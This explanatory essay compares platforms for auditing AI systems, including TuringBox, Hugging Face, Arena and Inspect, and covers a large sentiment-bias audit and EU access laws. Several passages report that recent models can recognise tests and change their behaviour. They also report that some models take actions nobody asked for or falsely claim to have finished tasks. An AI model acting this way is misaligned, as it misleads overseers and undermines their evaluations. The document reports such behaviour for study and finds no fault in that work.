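### Five properties

In their March 2018 preprint, Epstein and colleagues listed five properties that a general tool for studying AI systems should have:

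1. Customisable metrics: users can define their own measures and choose which stimuli to use.
2. Centralised implementation: users can run the exact version of a system, with its settings, on any input.
3. Centralised evaluation: the platform brings different benchmarks (standard tests) together, so that nobody has to rebuild them locally.
4. General compatibility: the platform can handle all existing AI problems of interest and add new ones in a consistent way.
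5. Full scope: it covers all three levels of access, from code in hand to systems "in the field".

They then compared eight platforms.

| Platform | Metrics | Implementation | Evaluation | Compatibility | Full scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| CloudCV | | | Yes | | |
| DeepMind PsychLab | Yes | | | | |
| FairML | | | | Yes | |
| OpenML | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |
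| ParlAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| Themis-ML | | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| TuringBox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The comparison favours TuringBox because the group scored its own platform on a design and the others on existing software. Full scope was the only property that no other platform had, and it was also the hardest to deliver.

Algorithmia came closest. According to GeekWire, a technology news site, it began as a marketplace where companies could find machine-learning algorithms for their own applications. It later switched to helping companies put them into use, and DataRobot, a larger firm, bought it in 2021. Algorithmia had raised $37.9 million, and more than 130,000 people had used its platform. A well-funded company with four of the five properties still gave up on the marketplace, although its customers wanted algorithms to use rather than to study.

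ParlAI, Facebook's framework for testing dialogue systems, has closed to new work. The owner archived the code and made it read-only on 3 November 2023, according to the notice on Facebook Research's *ParlAI General Discussions* page.

OpenML, which Jan van Rijn founded as a shared workspace for machine learning, has lasted more than ten years (Universiteit Leiden, 2025). Bischl and colleagues (2025) report in *OpenML* that its datasets, tasks and benchmarks have supported more than 1,500 studies. Even so, van Rijn complained in 2025 that the field had no standard way to share data, models and results.

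### An audit without a marketplace

Two months before the TuringBox demonstration, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), of the National Research Council Canada, published a much larger version of its sentiment test. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* tested 219 entries in a research competition for programs that score a tweet from 0 to 1 for anger, fear, joy or sadness, or for how positive it is overall.

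The sentences came from eleven templates, each with a slot for a person. The slot took one of 60 entries: 20 first names common among African Americans, 20 common among European Americans, and 20 phrases such as "my daughter" and "my son". Seven templates also had a slot for one of 20 emotion words, which gave 7 × 60 × 20 = 8,400 sentences. The other four were neutral, such as "I saw <person> in the market", and added 240, for a total of 8,640.

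To test for racial bias, they compared the average scores for African American and European American names in each of 144 combinations of template and emotion word. For gender, they compared 1,584 pairs of scores. They ran 438 tests, two on each of 219 entries, so some entries would look biased by chance. To correct for this, they divided the usual 5% significance threshold by 438 and counted only differences that met the new threshold. The table shows how many entries had each result on race.

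| Score | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Joy | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Sadness | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Positive feeling | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Of the 219 entries, 186 (85%) showed a significant difference by race and 167 (76%) by gender. The differences were small, averaging no more than 0.03, though one pair of sentences differed by 0.34. Kiritchenko and Mohammad left open whether a consistent difference of 0.03 would matter in practice.

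An entry without a significant difference could still be unfair. In the gender test for anger, these entries had larger differences between paired sentences than the entries that failed, but the differences, about 0.04 in each direction, cancelled out. Most of these entries also did badly in the competition, so their scores may have been erratic.

The title's "two hundred systems" also overstates the number, since the 219 entries came from 50 teams, many of which entered several of the five tasks. The study still compared a whole population of programs, as the TuringBox group wanted, and it needed no marketplace because the competition had already gathered them. The teams wanted to be ranked, and the rules let the organisers analyse the results however they liked. The organisers told the teams only that there was a second test set "of unknown origin" and explained its purpose afterwards,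 so no team could tune a program for it or hold back a biased one.

The teams ran their own programs and sent in the scores, so Kiritchenko and Mohammad never needed the code. But they could not say why most of the programs were biased, because they did not know enough about what each team had used to build them. They found a small bias in their own simple program, which was trained only on the competition's tweets, so those tweets were one possible source. Competitions also attract research prototypes, so the results may not apply to commercial products.

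### Downloading models

Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets, does much of what TuringBox's contributors were supposed to do. Anyone with an account can upload a model, and most models there can be downloaded by anyone, though some owners set conditions. Two researchers who download the same version can be sure they are studying the same model.

But Hugging Face mostly supplies the subject of an experiment. The examiner has to supply the rest, which usually means writing some code, and large models need expensive hardware. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their leading models for download, and Facebook's newsfeed is not on Hugging Face either.

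### Drawing developers in

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) solved the problem of attracting developers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the platform chooses which two anonymous models a visitor compares. The visitor can pick a winner, call a tie or reject both.

Arena can also start testing a model without its developer's help. It can list any model that people can download or reach through a public API, and its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, rules out stopping a public model's test once it has begun. Developers can still withdraw unreleased models and see their results in private, so selective uploading remains a problem for those models.

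Comparing models has also become a good business. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that Arena's paid evaluation service was bringing in $100 million a year. By October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to Yang Liang (2026) in *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资*, published on the Chinese news site DoNews. This money pays for upkeep that a non-profit TuringBox would have struggled to afford. But Arena has a conflict of interest, because it sells its service to some of the laboratories whose models it ranks.

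A company can enter a different model from the one it releases, as Meta did with Llama 4. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the version that Meta had published on Hugging Face. Under the 2026 policy, a developer that wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model if the released version is different.

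Critics have also questioned the rankings. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from Arena's votes. In their experiment, a model trained on a mix with 70% Arena data won 49.9% of comparisons on a related test, up from 23.5% with none. Arena objected that this test used 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes. The objection is fair, since the experiment does not show how far a model would rise in the real ranking, but the data could still be useful to developers.

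Arena also complained that the critics had put the share of open models at 8.8%, when Arena said it was 40.9%. Much of this dispute is about what counts as open. The published paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models that people can download but whose makers keep other parts private. Together they make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Arena estimated that private testing gained a company only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On Arena's scale, a model with an 11-point lead would win about 51.6% of votes against its rival, ignoring ties. Even an advantage this small can decide the order at the top. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that, in the worst case, removing the 0.003% of votes that matter most, or 30 in a million, could change the top rankings. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that dishonest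 companies could manipulate rankings of this kind.

For an examiner, the bigger problem is that votes measure what people like. The sociologist with the portraits of farm workers could not use Arena's main mode to give every model the same picture and compare their errors. Arena's new alignment ranking, which Yang also describes, comes a little closer to studying machine behaviour. It scores models on how often they take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. But Arena chooses these measures, whereas TuringBox would have let examiners invent their own.

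### Sharing tests

The closest thing to a box is probably a test written in Inspect, free software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A typical test has a dataset of prompts, a procedure for putting them to a model, and a scorer that grades the answers. A researcher can run the same test on different models, much as TuringBox's examiners would have added new algorithms to an existing box. Inspect Evals is a public collection of tests by many authors, and anyone can use it or propose an addition.

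The main difference is that Inspect has no marketplace. Researchers install it themselves, write new tests in Python, and pay for access to commercial models. The table compares all three platforms on the preprint's five properties.

| Property | Hugging Face | Arena | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customisable metrics | Yes, usually with some code | No | Yes, with some code |
| Centralised implementation | Yes, for uploaded models | Partly, since the platform usually picks the models | No, users connect to models themselves |
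| Centralised evaluation | Partly, through users' own leaderboards | Yes | Partly: a shared collection, but users run it themselves |
| General compatibility | Yes, for many kinds of model | Generative models only | Mainly language models |
| Full scope | No | No | No, unless users write their own field scripts |

AISI warns that recent models can recognise a test and change their behaviour as a result, a problem the TuringBox group did not discuss. To make its tests more realistic, AISI simulated a coding assistant working inside an AI company, using Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic. The original closed box was meant to remove everything except the stimulus, but such a bare and artificial setting may be what allows a model to recognise the test.

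### Access by law

None of these platforms can make a company open its newsfeed to researchers. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act goes some way towards this. It covers very large online platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU), including Facebook and Amazon's shop. In 2018, Facebook and Amazon were the two companies whose algorithms Rahwan most wanted to study.

Researchers apply to a national regulator, which can require the platform to hand over internal data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. The detailed rules for these applications took effect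 in October 2025.

Researchers could use this to study things a box could not show, such as how months of recommendations affected what real people read. But the law gives them a right only to data, so they cannot require Facebook to show different posts to two matched groups of users. They have to rely on whatever variation the data contain. The law also doesn't provide common software, so each team still has to build its own analysis.

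The EU's AI Act goes further for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to a model through an API or other means, including its source code, and can fine a company that refuses. A company therefore can't simply opt out, as it could have with TuringBox.

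However, this power belongs to the Commission, which can use it to check whether a company is obeying the law or to investigate systemic risks. A sociologist cannot use it for their own research. It also does not cover narrow programs that only guess ages or set prices. The AI Act lets a few officials and experts ask certain questions about systems that owners might prefer to keep closed. TuringBox would have depended on owners choosing to upload their systems, but examiners could have asked almost any question about them.

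### The knowledge gap today

In its tally of NIPS papers, the group counted each study once, however many systems it covered. This method works poorly now that a single study can cover dozens. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty and manipulation. The old method would count one study against 24 new systems, even though the study examined all 24.

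A better measure would be the number of pairs of system and behaviour tested, which for this study is 24 × 37 = 888. On that measure, research can keep up with new models more easily than it could in 2018, because running an existing test on another model takes mostly computing time. *Pressure Reveals Character* also found that models which did well on some behaviours tended to do well on others. If that holds generally, a few tests may give a fair first impression of a new model, though not of a behaviour that nobody has thought to test.

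Researchers still have many models to cover. Singh and colleagues counted 243 public models on Chatbot Arena between January 2024 and April 2025, 205 of which had quietly dropped out of the comparisons. A social scientist who spends two years on a study may therefore publish results about a model that few people still use. A shared test reduces this problem because others can repeat it on the latest models.

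These studies mostly concern language models, which are easy to access and to test in bulk. They provide little evidence about the gap for newsfeeds, prices and advertisements, where each study still takes a lot of separate work. The number of tests also doesn't show whether social scientists are designing them. AI systems can now write much of the code that kept social scientists out in 2018, so the shortage of programming skill matters less. Problems with academic incentives and access to companies' systems are harder to fix with software.
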